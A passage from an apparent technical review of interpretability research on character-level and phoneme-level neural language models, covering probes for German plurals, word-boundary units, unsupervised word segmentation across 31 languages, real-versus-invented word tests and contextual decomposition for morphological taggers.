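Hahn and Baroni used German plurals to test whether a network represents "more than one" separately from any particular ending. They trained the probe on nouns with plurals in "-n" (*Geschichten*, "stories"), "-s" (*Radios*) and "-e" (*Pferde*, "horses"), using 15 singulars and 15 plurals from each class. They then tested it on 127 nouns with plurals in "-r", such as *Lied* and *Lieder* ("songs"), and on 38 nouns whose plural differs only in its vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apples").

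Plurals tend to be longer than singulars, and in the training classes a final "e" is a strong clue to number. The authors therefore matched the singulars and plurals for length and for how many ended in "e". The table gives the percentage of forms that the probe labelled correctly, averaged over 200 random choices of training words.

| Source of the hidden states | New nouns in "-n", "-s", "-e" | Plurals in "-r" | Vowel change only |
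|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Plain recurrent network | 65.4 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 78.8 | 60.8 |
| Word-level model, with guesses | 77.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 |
| Word-level model, known words | 97.1 | 90.7 | 97.5 |

The LSTM's 78.8 percent on plurals in "-r" is the best evidence here that it represents something plurals have in common. None of the plurals used to train the probe ended in "r", and the autoencoder's result was close to chance. Oddly, the LSTM did better on this new class than on new nouns from the classes used in training. Many plurals in "-r" belong to very common nouns, such as *Kind* ("child") and *Haus* ("house"), which may have helped.

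The LSTM's score fell to 60.8 percent on nouns whose plural changes only a vowel, such as *Apfel* and *Äpfel* ("apples"). A probe that relied only on endings would score exactly 50 percent on these nouns, because the singular and plural end alike and would get the same label. The other 10.8 points might come from an abstract plural or from the letters "ä", "ö" and "ü". Nouns that take both a vowel change and a suffix, such as *Saft* and *Säfte* ("juices"), were in the class of their suffix, so some training plurals probably contained these letters. The autoencoder's states also reflect the letters of the word, but it scored only 51.9 percent, which makes the letter explanation less likely without excluding it.

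The drop on nouns like *Äpfel* suggests that much of what the probe detected as "plural" was closer to "this noun has a plural suffix", even a new one. If the plural were fully abstract, the probe should have done about as well on *Äpfel* as on *Lieder*. The training text contained enough information for this, since the word-level model reached 97.5 percent on the vowel-change nouns in its vocabulary. But that model starts with a separate list of numbers for each word form, so the similar spelling of *Apfel* and *Äpfel* doesn't affect it. The LSTM has to derive the difference from one letter near the start of the word and retain it until the end.

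The evidence on vowel changes is weak. The published standard error of 0.6 points accounts only for variation from the choice of training words. The choice of test nouns could add a standard error of up to 5.6 points, if the 76 forms of the 38 nouns count as independent tests. The result of 60.8 percent is less than two such errors above chance.

An earlier version of the experiment also gave different results. In slides from October 2018, Hahn and Baroni reported 88.2 percent for the LSTM on plurals in "-r" but only 52.8 percent on vowel changes, below the autoencoder's 59.2. The autoencoder had also scored 73.8 percent on plurals in "-r", so many of the answers must have been predictable from spelling. The slides mention matching the lengths of the words but not balancing the final "e". The later version had better controls and a more favourable result for vowel changes, but the size of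 the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on that result.

Later work did test whether a character-level network uses the information about plurals that a probe finds in it. In *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs to spell the plural of a noun from its singular and its grammatical gender. For nouns that the network had given the wrong ending, they then shifted its hidden state in the direction that made a probe more likely to predict the right one. This corrected 43 percent of the errors on nouns that take "-n" or "-en", between 18 and 25 percent for three other classes, and about 9 percent for "-s". It also garbled between 6 and 15 percent of the plurals, depending on the class. The network therefore used at least some of the information that the probe had found, though this information concerned which ending to choose,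 not whether a noun was plural.

Dankers and colleagues also found that the network used word length as a shortcut for predicting plurals. German nouns with plurals in "-s" tend to be short, and the network produced "-s" less often when the researchers lengthened such nouns by putting *See*, *Haupt* or *Lieblings* in front. The last part of a German compound normally determines its plural, so the extra letters should have made no difference.

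### Agreement, missing words and the cost of having no boundaries

The LSTMs also did well on sentence tasks that seem to require words. In German, Hahn and Baroni compared the probabilities of phrases that differed only in the article, such as *der*, *die* or *das* before *sehr rote Baum* ("very red tree"). A baseline that counted word sequences fell to chance once an adjective separated the article from the noun, but the LSTM still often identified the right article. It chose the right case well over 80 percent of the time with three words in between. In Italian, on combinations of adjective and noun that never occurred in training, it matched nouns to articles by gender 93.1 percent of the time, against 97.4 percent for the word-level model. When choosing among five options for the missing word in sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories, it scored 34.1 percent after training on Wikipedia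 and 59.0 percent after training on nineteenth-century novels, against 37.1 and 63.3 percent for the word-level model.

The authors concluded that a built-in vocabulary helps but isn't strictly necessary. Their word-level model was a weak comparison, though, because so many words were missing from its vocabulary. *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2022) made a fairer comparison with similar LSTMs trained on 9 million words of transcribed audiobooks. Its word-level model spelled out rare words letter by letter. The study tested whether networks gave higher probability to real words such as "brick" than to invented ones such as "blick", whether they gave higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and whether their hidden states reflected human judgements of similarity in meaning. Removing word boundaries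 reduced performance by 2 to 28 percent in relative terms, depending on the task. Adding boundaries from an automatic segmentation algorithm, which had an F1 of about 75 on letters, improved the results on two of the three tasks. So the networks trained without boundaries had not learned all the useful information that boundaries provide, at least from 9 million words.

### Looking for boundary units

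To find units that track word boundaries, Hahn and Baroni took 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the last letter of a word. They labeled each position 1 if it ended a word and 0 if it did not, then calculated how strongly each hidden unit's value correlated with the label. Only a few units in each network had a high correlation. Hahn and Baroni missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they required a correlation of at least 0.70, and found them after a reviewer suggested looking again.

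The best unit in the LSTMs had a correlation of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. With 10,000 positions, the best of several thousand unrelated units would reach only about 0.04 by chance, so the number of units searched does not explain these correlations.

They then tested how well that unit alone could identify word ends, using a probe whose single parameter was a threshold. The probe marked a boundary whenever the unit's value passed the threshold. On running text, this gave an F1 of 87.7 in English, 86.6 in German and 85.6 in Italian, compared with 93.0, 91.9 and 92.2 for a probe that used the whole hidden state. Because running text repeats the same common words, they added a stricter test, in which half the positions were word ends and no test word had appeared in the probe's training. The networks themselves had probably seen most of these words many times. The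 table gives accuracies for this stricter test.

| What the probe used | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, best unit | 77.5 | 80.8 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, whole state | 90.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Plain network, best unit | 65.9 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Plain network, whole state | 76.8 | 75.8 | 75.9 |

In English, the whole state was 12.5 points better than the best unit, so a good deal of the boundary information was in other units. In German, the whole state did worse than the best unit, even though it includes that unit and so can't contain less information. The likely reason is overfitting, since the probe on the whole state had to fit at least 1,024 weights to 1,000 positions, while the probe on the best unit needed only a threshold. The 79.7 percent therefore probably understates how much boundary information the German hidden states contain.

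These accuracies need a better baseline than the authors' 50 percent, since Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, found that untrained networks can reach 68 percent on a similar test. Italian shows how letters alone could produce such a score, because most Italian words end in a vowel. If 85 percent of word-final letters and 35 percent of other letters were vowels, a unit that only detected vowels would have a correlation of 0.51 with word ends and an accuracy of 75 percent, close to the results for the Italian boundary unit. The authors' plotted example suggests that the unit does more than detect vowels. In *Sommo Pontefice*, a title of the Pope, it did not peak at the end of *Sommo*, although that word ends in a vowel. But one example is weaker evidence than a comparison with a probe trained on the last few letters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a more general remedy,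 conditional probing, which measures how much the hidden states add to such a baseline.

The 2018 slides include a comparison with short letter sequences, but for a different test. Hahn and Baroni trained a classifier to find the first letter of each word from how improbable each character was under the network's predictions, how spread out its predictions for the next character were, and how much the preceding text helped to predict the following text. They computed the same measures from an n-gram model of eight characters. The LSTM's F1 was 63 in English, 55 in German and 60 in Italian, against 53, 39 and 44 for the n-gram model. The LSTM's measures clearly worked better, especially in German, but in English the n-gram model achieved most of the LSTM's score. The published paper leaves this comparison out and has no n-gram baseline for the boundary units.

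Deleting the spaces also left punctuation in the text, which marks where some words end. A comma or full stop can normally follow only a complete word, so keeping track of where a word could end helps a network predict punctuation. Christiansen and colleagues (1998), whom Hahn and Baroni cite, had found that a network trained to predict the ends of utterances also predicted them at the ends of words. The boundary unit might therefore serve only to predict punctuation. Comparing its value with the probability of a following comma or full stop, as Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did for spaces, would have tested this. Even if it did serve only that purpose, the network would still have learned something about words, since most words in a text have no punctuation after them.

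### "Haupt", "-lich" and "Los Angeles"

The unit's mistakes reveal more about what it learned than its accuracy does. In the German *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task"), it marked boundaries after *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*, the parts of the compound. In English, it separated "co-" from "produced" and had a weaker peak after "pro". It also peaked after "but" in the surname "Buttrich", because the network reads from left to right and had not yet reached "trich".

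Hahn and Baroni listed the 30 word pairs that the German boundary unit most often failed to separate in the stricter test. Of these, 24 were frequent sequences such as *bis zu* ("up to") and *je nach* ("depending on"), which a linguist could reasonably treat as single expressions. Three were city names such as "Los Angeles". The last three were *Bau* ("building") followed by *von*, *der* or *des* ("of" or "of the"), which are often needed after *Bau* to introduce the thing built.

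They also listed the strings that the unit most often cut out of longer words. These included:

- parts of many compounds, such as *haupt* and *land*
- prefixes that also occur as separate words, such as *auf* ("on") and *nach* ("after")
- suffixes, such as "-lich" in *südlich* ("southern")
- common words that happened to occur inside others, such as *sie* ("she") in *sieben* ("seven")

The list also contains "-chaft", although the suffix in *Wissenschaft* ("science") is "-schaft". The misplaced boundary makes sense if the unit responds to the preceding characters. *Wissens*, the genitive of *Wissen* ("knowledge"), is a familiar form that also begins compounds, so the unit peaks after the "s". The unit also marks the boundary in *südlich* before the network has read any of "-lich". The errors are therefore better evidence that the network recognises the end of a familiar string than that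 it represents the suffix that follows.

These lists look tidy partly because they leave out strings of one or two letters, which were hard to interpret. Hahn and Baroni's 2018 slides excluded only single letters, which would have taken up a third of the list. Of the 30 most common English strings that remained, 17 were affixes, but eight were syllables such as "la" and "ta" with no obvious linguistic basis. The 24 grammatical sequences also need a comparison, because the most frequent word pairs in any German text consist largely of grammatical words. Showing that the unit treats *bis zu* as one expression would require evidence that it misses this boundary more often than the boundaries in equally frequent pairs.

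### Are words "soft" units?

Hahn and Baroni take these errors as support for the view that being a word is a useful but "soft" property that emerges from learning, rather than a fixed building block of language. On this view, the network has a strong boundary between most words, a weaker one inside a compound, and little or none inside a fixed expression.

The boundary unit alone is weak evidence for this. Any hidden unit can take intermediate values, and a poor detector of ordinary words would also make mistakes on compounds and common phrases. *Hauptaufgabe* and *sieben* help to distinguish the two explanations. Both begin with a familiar string, but only *Hauptaufgabe* has a morpheme boundary after that string. The unit marked a boundary in both words, as it would if it tracked familiar strings of any kind. A fairer test of soft boundaries would compare the unit's values after many familiar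 strings, matched for frequency, some followed by a real morpheme boundary and some not.

A measurement in the 2018 slides supports the idea better. Hahn and Baroni calculated how much the previous 20 characters helped the German LSTM predict the next 20. On average, they helped less at word boundaries than inside words, and less still at boundaries between larger phrases. The network's predictions thus reflected boundaries of different strengths, in an order that matched the grammar. This still doesn't show that the network contains words as units, soft or hard. Text may simply become less predictable at larger boundaries, and a good model of it would then show the same pattern.

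### What a correlation cannot show

Hahn and Baroni also write that tracking boundaries is important enough for the network to have a specialised unit for it. This is a claim about the unit's function, but their evidence is only that its value correlates with word ends, and it is unknown whether the networks use the boundary units. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write that even a successful intervention doesn't establish that researchers have found the only mechanism.

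As with the earlier word unit, the missing experiment is to disable the boundary unit and test the network again. This could show whether the network becomes worse at predicting the first letter of the next word but not letters inside words. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) used this method on an Italian word-level LSTM, disabling each of its 1,300 units in turn, and found a small number that mattered for agreement between singular and plural forms. It repeated the search in 20 networks of the same design and found at least one such unit in each.

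A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because other units also carry boundary information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of language model. Disabling a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which also removed the information from the other units, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Removing a direction would be the more informative test for the English LSTM, because its whole state predicted boundaries so much better than its best unit did.

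*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that correlations can help predict how a model will respond to new inputs, even without an intervention, and tests such predictions across many trained models. Hahn and Baroni propose that the plain recurrent networks did worse on tasks involving words partly because they tracked boundaries less well. They had only two designs, one of them possibly undertrained, so they could not separate this effect from those of other differences between the designs. Someone could train several dozen LSTMs from different starting points and check whether those with more accurate boundary information also choose the right German article more often.

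## Finding words in phoneme sequences from 31 languages

Hahn and Baroni looked for word boundaries in a network's hidden states. An older method needs only predictions of the next symbol. That symbol is often hard to predict at a boundary, as it is after "break", so a point where prediction suddenly gets harder may be a boundary.

In 1955, the linguist Zellig Harris looked for words in phoneme sequences without using a neural network or probabilities. He wrote utterances as strings of phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, and counted how many different phonemes could follow each opening sequence. In "He's clever", he found 9 possible successors after the first phoneme, 14 after the second, 29 after "he" and 29 again after "he's". The count then fell to 11 after the "k" sound of "clever" and to 7 after the "l". Cutting at the high counts divided "He's quicker" into "he", "'s",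 "quick" and "er", so the method found a suffix as well as words. But it made two false cuts in "taxi" and missed the "-ed" of "disturbed".

Harris ignored how often each successor occurred. Later methods take frequency into account but still use his idea. *DUET* (2026), which splits words into morphemes in languages with little written text, proposes cuts based on how uncertain the next symbol is and, reading backwards, how uncertain the previous one is.

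Elman (1990) brought the idea to neural networks. He generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words, ran them together into a stream of 4,963 letters, and trained a recurrent network with 20 hidden units to predict the next letter. After ten passes, the error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on. The "y" of "they" was ambiguous, presumably because "the" is already a complete word. Elman expected the same effect to turn some frequent phrases into single units, and noted that young children also treat some phrases this way. A vocabulary of 15 words is a very easy case, and he did not offer the simulation as a model of how children learn words. He concluded that letter sequences contain clues to where units begin and end, and that a simple recurrent network can extract them.

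Christiansen, Allen and Seidenberg (1998), in *Learning to Segment Speech Using Multiple Cues*, used a different clue, the ends of utterances. Every utterance ends with a complete word, so a network that has learned that utterances often end after "dog" should also expect an ending, to some degree, when "dog" appears mid-utterance. They trained a recurrent network on 8,181 utterances addressed to babies, about 24,600 words, and had it predict both the next phoneme and whether the utterance was about to end. They counted a word boundary wherever the second prediction rose above its average.

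Christiansen, Conway and Curtin report in *Multiple-Cue Integration in Language Acquisition* that, on new utterances, 38.7 percent of the words the network cut out were real words of the utterance, and that it found 41.0 percent of all the words. Information about stress raised these figures to 42.7 and 44.9 percent. A word counted only if the network got both of its ends right. Of 50 words that had not occurred in training, the network cut out 11 correctly without stress information and 23 with it. The method is inherently weak on words such as "the", which almost never end an utterance.

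### Four cues and three rules

In 2025, Goriely and Buttery applied both ideas to modern networks and many more languages. They trained small versions of GPT-2, a transformer, on transcripts of speech to and around children in 31 languages, counting British and North American English separately. They represented each phoneme as one symbol and deleted the word boundaries, but kept a symbol for the end of each utterance.

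Before each phoneme, such a network gives a probability to every phoneme and to the utterance-end symbol. Goriely and Buttery took four cues from these probabilities:

- entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many symbols
- loss, −log₂ p for the phoneme that actually comes next
- rank, the place of that phoneme in a list of all symbols from most to least probable
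- utterance-boundary probability, the probability of the utterance-end symbol

Suppose a network gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "t" 0.25, "s" 0.125 and the end of the utterance 0.125. The entropy is 1.75 bits and the utterance-boundary probability is 0.125, regardless of what comes next. If "t" comes next, the loss is 2 bits and the rank is 2.

They then tried three rules for turning a cue into boundaries. The peak rule places a boundary wherever the cue is higher than at the positions on either side, the threshold rule wherever the cue exceeds a fixed value, and the relative rule wherever the cue has risen by more than a fixed amount since the previous position. Goriely and Buttery acknowledge that the threshold and relative rules are not fully unsupervised, because they had to learn one value for each.

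The utterance "I see a monkey" shows how the rules differ. The entropies below are invented for illustration. The entropy before "I" is 3.8 bits, the threshold is 3.5 bits, and the relative rule requires a rise of more than 0.3 bits.

| Next sound | Entropy before it | Change | A word starts here | Peak | Threshold | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4.2 | +0.4 | yes | cut | cut | cut |
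| ee | 2.9 | −1.3 | no | – | – | – |
| a | 3.9 | +1.0 | yes | – | cut | cut |
| m | 4.5 | +0.6 | yes | cut | cut | cut |
| o | 2.1 | −2.4 | no | – | – | – |
| n | 2.6 | +0.5 | no | cut | – | cut |
| k | 0.9 | −1.7 | no | – | – | – |
| ey | 0.6 | −0.3 | no | – | – | – |

The peak rule gives "I | see a | mo | nkey". It finds two of the three boundaries and adds a false one, for an F1 of 0.67. It cannot find the boundaries on both sides of "a", because "a" is only one phoneme long and two neighbouring positions cannot both be peaks. The false cut comes from a small rise after "mo", where "mother", "money" and "much" are still possible. The relative rule finds all three boundaries but makes the same false cut (F1 0.86). Requiring a larger rise would remove the false cut, but also the true one before "see". The threshold rule finds all three boundaries with no false cuts, but only because 3.5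 suits these numbers. At 4.0 it would miss "a", and at 2.5 it would cut both "see" and "monkey" in two.

Both faults of the peak rule appeared in the English network. In "can I help you by opening your fingers", the rule missed the boundary before "help" with all four cues, because the boundary before "I" is only one phoneme earlier. With three of the cues, it also split "fingers" in two.

Harris wanted to find morphemes as well as words, but Goriely and Buttery scored their networks only against the spaces in ordinary spelling. A cut before the "-s" of "fingers" would therefore count as a mistake. They note that their method may sometimes find morphemes, but they did not test it against a list of morphemes.

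### How much speech the networks needed

The amount of transcribed speech ranges from about 43,000 words for Farsi to millions for North American English, so Goriely and Buttery trained networks of four sizes and used the larger ones only for languages with enough text. The last column shows how often the utterance-boundary probability produced the best segmentation for a language.

| Size | Weights | Phonemes of text | Words (approx.) | Languages | Best with utterance-boundary probability |
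|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 400,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 31 | 17 |
| Small | 600,000 | 700,000 | 180,000 | 17 | 12 |
| Medium | 5 million | 1.8 million | 500,000 | 11 | 8 |
| Large | 19 million | 18 million | 5 million | 1 | 1 |

The utterance-boundary probability was the best overall cue at every size. Entropy was best for the remaining languages in the Small and Medium groups, including Italian. Loss and rank were best only among the Tiny networks. The relative rule was best most often, although English did best with peaks at all four sizes.

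This success qualifies the claim that the networks learned without word boundaries, because the end of every utterance is also the end of a word. *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* (2025) reports an average of 3.41 words per utterance in one widely used corpus of English speech to young children. In a text with that average, utterance ends mark about 29 percent of word ends. The networks still had to generalize from these to the unmarked word ends within utterances, which were the only ones Goriely and Buttery scored. But their best cue requires some boundaries in the training text, whereas Elman's prediction error does not.

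Segmentation improved clearly between the Tiny and Small networks but little after that. Goriely and Buttery also trained a probe, borrowed from Hahn and Baroni, on the networks' final layer, and its accuracy followed the same pattern. They concluded that about 180,000 words are enough for such a network to learn word-like units. Hahn and Baroni had trained on about 13,000 times as much English.

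The figure of 180,000 is only rough, though, because nothing between 20,000 and 180,000 words was tested and the Small networks had 50% more weights than the Tiny ones. Overtraining may also have worsened the Tiny networks' results. Goriely and Buttery saved each network every 20,000 steps and kept the version that predicted new text best. Each step used 32 sequences of 128 phonemes, so a Tiny network had gone through its text about 800 times by the first save. For many Tiny networks, this first version was the best, so an earlier one might have been better.

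Finding words in these transcripts is easier than finding them in speech. Software produced the phonemes from ordinary spelling, which removes differences in accent and much of the variation in how people pronounce a word. The 31 languages are also less diverse than one might expect, since most are European or Asian and none come from Africa or Australia.

### Untrained networks that find Italian word ends

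The 50 percent that Hahn and Baroni took as chance is too low for some languages. When Goriely and Buttery trained the same probe on networks with random weights, it scored 51 percent in French but 68 percent in Italian.

This is because four vowels account for 84 percent of word endings in the Italian transcripts. Balancing the numbers of word ends and other positions does not remove this clue.

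Goriely and Buttery measured how uneven the endings are in each language by dividing the entropy of words' last phonemes by its maximum, log₂ n for n phonemes. The ratio is 1 if all phonemes are equally common at the ends of words and 0 if every word ends in the same one. It was lowest in Italian (0.51) and highest in French (0.84). In a language with 32 phonemes, a ratio of 0.51 would mean that the last phoneme is as uncertain as a choice among about 6 equally likely ones, and 0.84 would mean about 18.

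Across languages, this measure correlated with the probe's accuracy on the untrained network (−0.69). The correlation weakened to −0.52 for the trained Tiny networks and was no longer significant for the trained Small and Medium ones. This would be expected if the trained networks had learned something about word ends beyond which phonemes are common there. In every language, the probe was also significantly more accurate with the trained network than with the untrained one.

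This correction cannot be applied directly to the earlier work on written text. The best single unit in Hahn and Baroni's Italian LSTM identified word ends with 75.5 percent accuracy, only 7.5 points above the 68 percent baseline, but that baseline was measured on phonemes in speech to children, and Hahn and Baroni used letters in an encyclopedia. Spelling can change the distribution of word endings a great deal. Written French keeps many final letters that nobody pronounces, such as "e", "s" and "t", so its low baseline for speech is a poor guide to French text. The networks and tests differ too. The 68 percent comes from a probe on the whole state of a small transformer, while the 75.5 percent comes from a threshold on one unit of an LSTM.

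Accuracies also do not add up in this way. A trained network may recognise the end of a familiar word in exactly the places where the final vowel also gives the right answer, and this overlap would hide most of what the network had learned. The proper baseline is an untrained copy of the same LSTM, reading the same Wikipedia text and tested with the same probe, which Hahn and Baroni did not report.

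An untrained network is also a fairly weak baseline. Its random weights preserve the last few phonemes but don't pick out the combinations that matter. Counts of short phoneme sequences would be a stronger baseline, and researchers had used them to calculate similar cues for years before Goriely and Buttery. Their paper doesn't compare the networks with such counts, so part of the trained networks' advantage over their untrained copies may come from learning short sequences.

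### Why short words inflate the score

The segmentation scores have a different problem because they depend partly on word length. Goriely and Buttery also applied their cues and rules to the untrained networks, whose predictions contain no information about words, so the resulting boundaries are essentially random. These boundaries got F1 scores from 20 in Quechua to 55 in Cantonese. Of all the languages, Quechua has the longest words in the transcripts, averaging 6.2 phonemes, and Cantonese has the shortest, averaging 2.4. Shorter words mean more boundaries, so a random boundary is more likely to be right.

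The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If words have L phonemes on average, about one position in L is a boundary. Someone who marks half of all positions at random will have a precision of 1/L and a recall of 1/2, which gives

F1 = 2 × (1/L) × (1/2) / (1/L + 1/2) = 2 / (L + 2).

Marking each position as a word boundary with probability one half gives an expected F1 score of 0.45 when words average 2.4 phonemes and 0.24 when they average 6.2. Marking every position scores higher, at 0.59 and 0.28.

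The Cantonese score of 55 is higher than the 45 expected from marking half the positions. Each reported score is the best of twelve combinations of cue and rule, some of which can mark nearly every position. The Quechua score is lower than expected. The formula for the expected score ignores that the ends of utterances don't count, which leaves fewer boundaries to find. For example, words in the English corpus described in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* average 2.87 phonemes, so the formula gives 0.41. But an average utterance has 9.8 phonemes, with 8.8 positions between them, and only 2.4 of those positions are word boundaries. Marking half of the positions therefore gives 0.35.

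The correlation between word length and score was −0.94 for the untrained networks, −0.71 for the Tiny ones and −0.79 for the Small ones. For the Medium networks it was −0.42, which is not significant, though with eleven languages only a correlation stronger than about 0.6 would be significant. A higher score in Cantonese than in Quechua is therefore not evidence that the Cantonese network learned more about words. Each network can be compared with its own untrained version, and the trained networks did significantly better in every language.

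These experiments show that word boundaries can be recovered from the predictions and hidden states of networks that were given no word boundaries except those at the ends of utterances. Goriely and Buttery suggest that the networks track boundaries because this helps them predict phonemes, but they did not test this explanation by intervening in the networks.

They did show that the cues can be used to find useful groups of phonemes. Using predictions from a phoneme network, they built vocabularies of 16,000 subword tokens by repeatedly joining the pair of symbols least likely to have a boundary between them. (Some byte-level models group their input by entropy in a similar way.) They then trained language models on these tokens and compared them with a model trained on tokens from the usual method, which joins frequent pairs. On BabySLM, which tests whether a model prefers real words to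 invented ones, the model scored 71.2 percent with the usual tokens, 81.3 percent with tokens based on entropy and 84.4 percent with tokens based on utterance-boundary probability.

### "Sending" and "monding"

A network could mark the ends of words without knowing which strings are words. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) tested whether language models can tell real words from invented ones. For each of 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare English words, a program generated an invented word of the same length with similarly common syllable combinations, such as "monding" for "sending". A model passed if it gave the real word a higher probability than the invented one, with only a space before each, so guessing would score 50 percent.

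Unlike Goriely and Buttery's networks, these models had learned from written English with spaces, which showed where each word began and ended. Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained some of the models on 10 million words and took the others from earlier work. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each selected model got right.

| Model | Input | Weights | Training text | Frequent words | Rare words |
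|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, smallest | characters | 0.5 million | 10 million words | 97.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama, largest | characters | 22 million | 10 million words | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-2 | characters | 85 million | 100 million words | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| Llama, largest | subword tokens | 30 million | 10 million words | 83.6 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2 | subword tokens | 98 million | 100 million words | 35.6 | 79.1 |
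| Pythia, largest | subword tokens | 1.4 billion | 825 gigabytes | 87.8 | 81.6 |

The character-level models did extremely well. Even the smallest beat the largest Pythia, which has nearly 3,000 times as many weights and was trained on vastly more text. Le Godais and colleagues had already reported about 95 percent for character-level LSTMs in 2017, so the result does not depend on the transformer. When Bunzeck and Zarrieß put the words into suitable sentences, most of the gap disappeared for frequent words, and the largest Pythia reached 97.9 percent. The gap returned in random sentences. They concluded that subword models need context to recognise words reliably.

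The gap may be partly due to the scoring, however. Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged the loss over the symbols of each word. A frequent word is often a single subword token, while the invented word paired with it may be three. Suppose the real word has a loss of 10 bits and the three tokens of the invented word have losses of 12, 4 and 2. The invented word is far less probable, with a total loss of 18 bits, but its average loss is only 6, so it gets the better score. This would explain how GPT-2 with subword tokens could score 35.6 percent, well below chance, on frequent words but 79.1 percent on rare ones, which are more likely to consist of several tokens. The character-level scores do not have this problem, because the two words in a pair always have the same number of letters.

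Bunzeck and Zarrieß also tested their models at intervals during training. The character-level models learned to recognise frequent words early and improved on grammar later, whereas the subword models improved on both together. They see the first pattern as closer to a child's development. But the two smaller character-level Llamas finished with only 52.7 and 51.1 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test on which guessing scores 50 percent. Those two models learned words but hardly any grammar, so they provide little evidence about the order in which models learn the two.

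### When the invented word sounds more like English

A model might assign a higher probability to "sending" than to "monding" because it has stored "sending", or because its sounds or letters form more typical sequences. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, found that many such tests do not distinguish between these explanations. In 70.3 percent of the BabySLM pairs, the real word has the more probable sequences of three phonemes, so a model that used only those sequences could score about 70 percent. In Goriely and Buttery's experiment, the 71.2 percent for ordinary subword tokens is barely above that level and is therefore weak evidence of stored words, but the 84.4 percent for tokens based on utterance boundaries is well above it.

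Ku and Pierrehumbert built a test of 4,129 pairs, each with a real word and an invented one. In about half, the two words had similarly probable sequences of three phonemes. In the other 2,000, the real word had an unusual sound sequence and the invented word had a very typical one. Their models, which predicted missing subword tokens from the context on both sides, got 77 to 82 percent right on the matched pairs whose real word consisted of several tokens. On the other 2,000 pairs, the models trained on less phonemic text got 48 to 51 percent right, about what guessing would give, and those trained on more got 40 to 44 percent.

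Ku and Pierrehumbert infer that such scores reflect how familiar a word sounds more than whether the model knows it as a word. That seems right as a warning about the test, but the baseline here is zero rather than the usual 50 percent, because a model that relied only on sequences of three phonemes would get every reversed pair wrong. A score of 40 to 50 percent therefore suggests that the models had some knowledge of particular words, and that typical sound sequences often outweighed it.

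The objection is also weaker for the character-level models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß generated their invented words with the same program that was used for BabySLM. It does not control for sequences of three sounds, so their pairs may well have the same bias. But a bias of that size would explain a score of only about 70 percent, and the character-level GPT-2 scored 98.7 percent on frequent words and 97.3 percent on rare ones. It had very probably stored the spellings of thousands of words. Ku and Pierrehumbert left character-level models for future work, so it is still unknown whether the model would pick the real word over an invented one with a more typical spelling.

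## Which letters a morphological tagger relies on

A morphological tagger reads the letters of a word and predicts grammatical features such as feminine gender, plural number or past tense. It learns from labelled examples, whereas the networks described so far learned by predicting the next symbol in unlabelled text. The labels don't indicate which letters express a feature, so researchers can check whether the letters that most affect the tagger's predictions are the ones a linguist would pick out.

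Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, did this for Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. For each language they trained two networks on 16,000 to 63,000 different words. One was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines an LSTM that reads the word forwards with one that reads it backwards. The other was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the word. Both networks read each word without the surrounding sentence.

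The convolutional network predicted 94.8 percent of the features correctly in Finnish, 88.9 percent in Spanish and 90.1 percent in Swedish, and the LSTM was within a percentage point of those scores in each language. Always choosing the most common value of each feature would have scored 82.2, 72.4 and 69.8 percent.

### Dividing a score among the letters

Godin and colleagues traced these answers back to letters using contextual decomposition, an attribution method that Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) devised in *Beyond Word Importance* for LSTMs that classify reviews. The method was designed to score the parts of a phrase separately. In "used to be my favorite", it gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four older methods tended to rate "favorite" as neutral or negative because the phrase around it was negative.

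The method divides every value z that the network computes into two parts:

z = β + γ,

where β comes from the letters under study and γ from everything else. It then carries both parts through each later step until they reach the score for an answer such as "feminine".

A small convolution shows how this works. Take the Spanish verb form *gusta* ("likes") and a filter that looks at two neighbouring letters at a time. The real network represents each letter by 50 numbers, but suppose that one is enough, with g = 0.5, u = −0.5, s = 0, t = −1 and a = 1. The filter multiplies the first letter by 1 and the second by 3 and adds the results. For "ta", this gives

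z = 1 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 2.

If the letter under study is the final "a", then β = 3 and γ = −1.

The network then replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. This makes the effect of one part depend on whether the other is already there. If "a" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and "t" then lowers it to 2. If "t" comes first, the output stays at 0, and "a" then raises it to 2. Contextual decomposition averages over the possible orders, so "a" gets (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and "t" gets (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5. The two still add up to 2. Murdoch and colleagues note the connection with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Real filters also add a constant, which makes three parts and six orders. The constant's share goes into γ.

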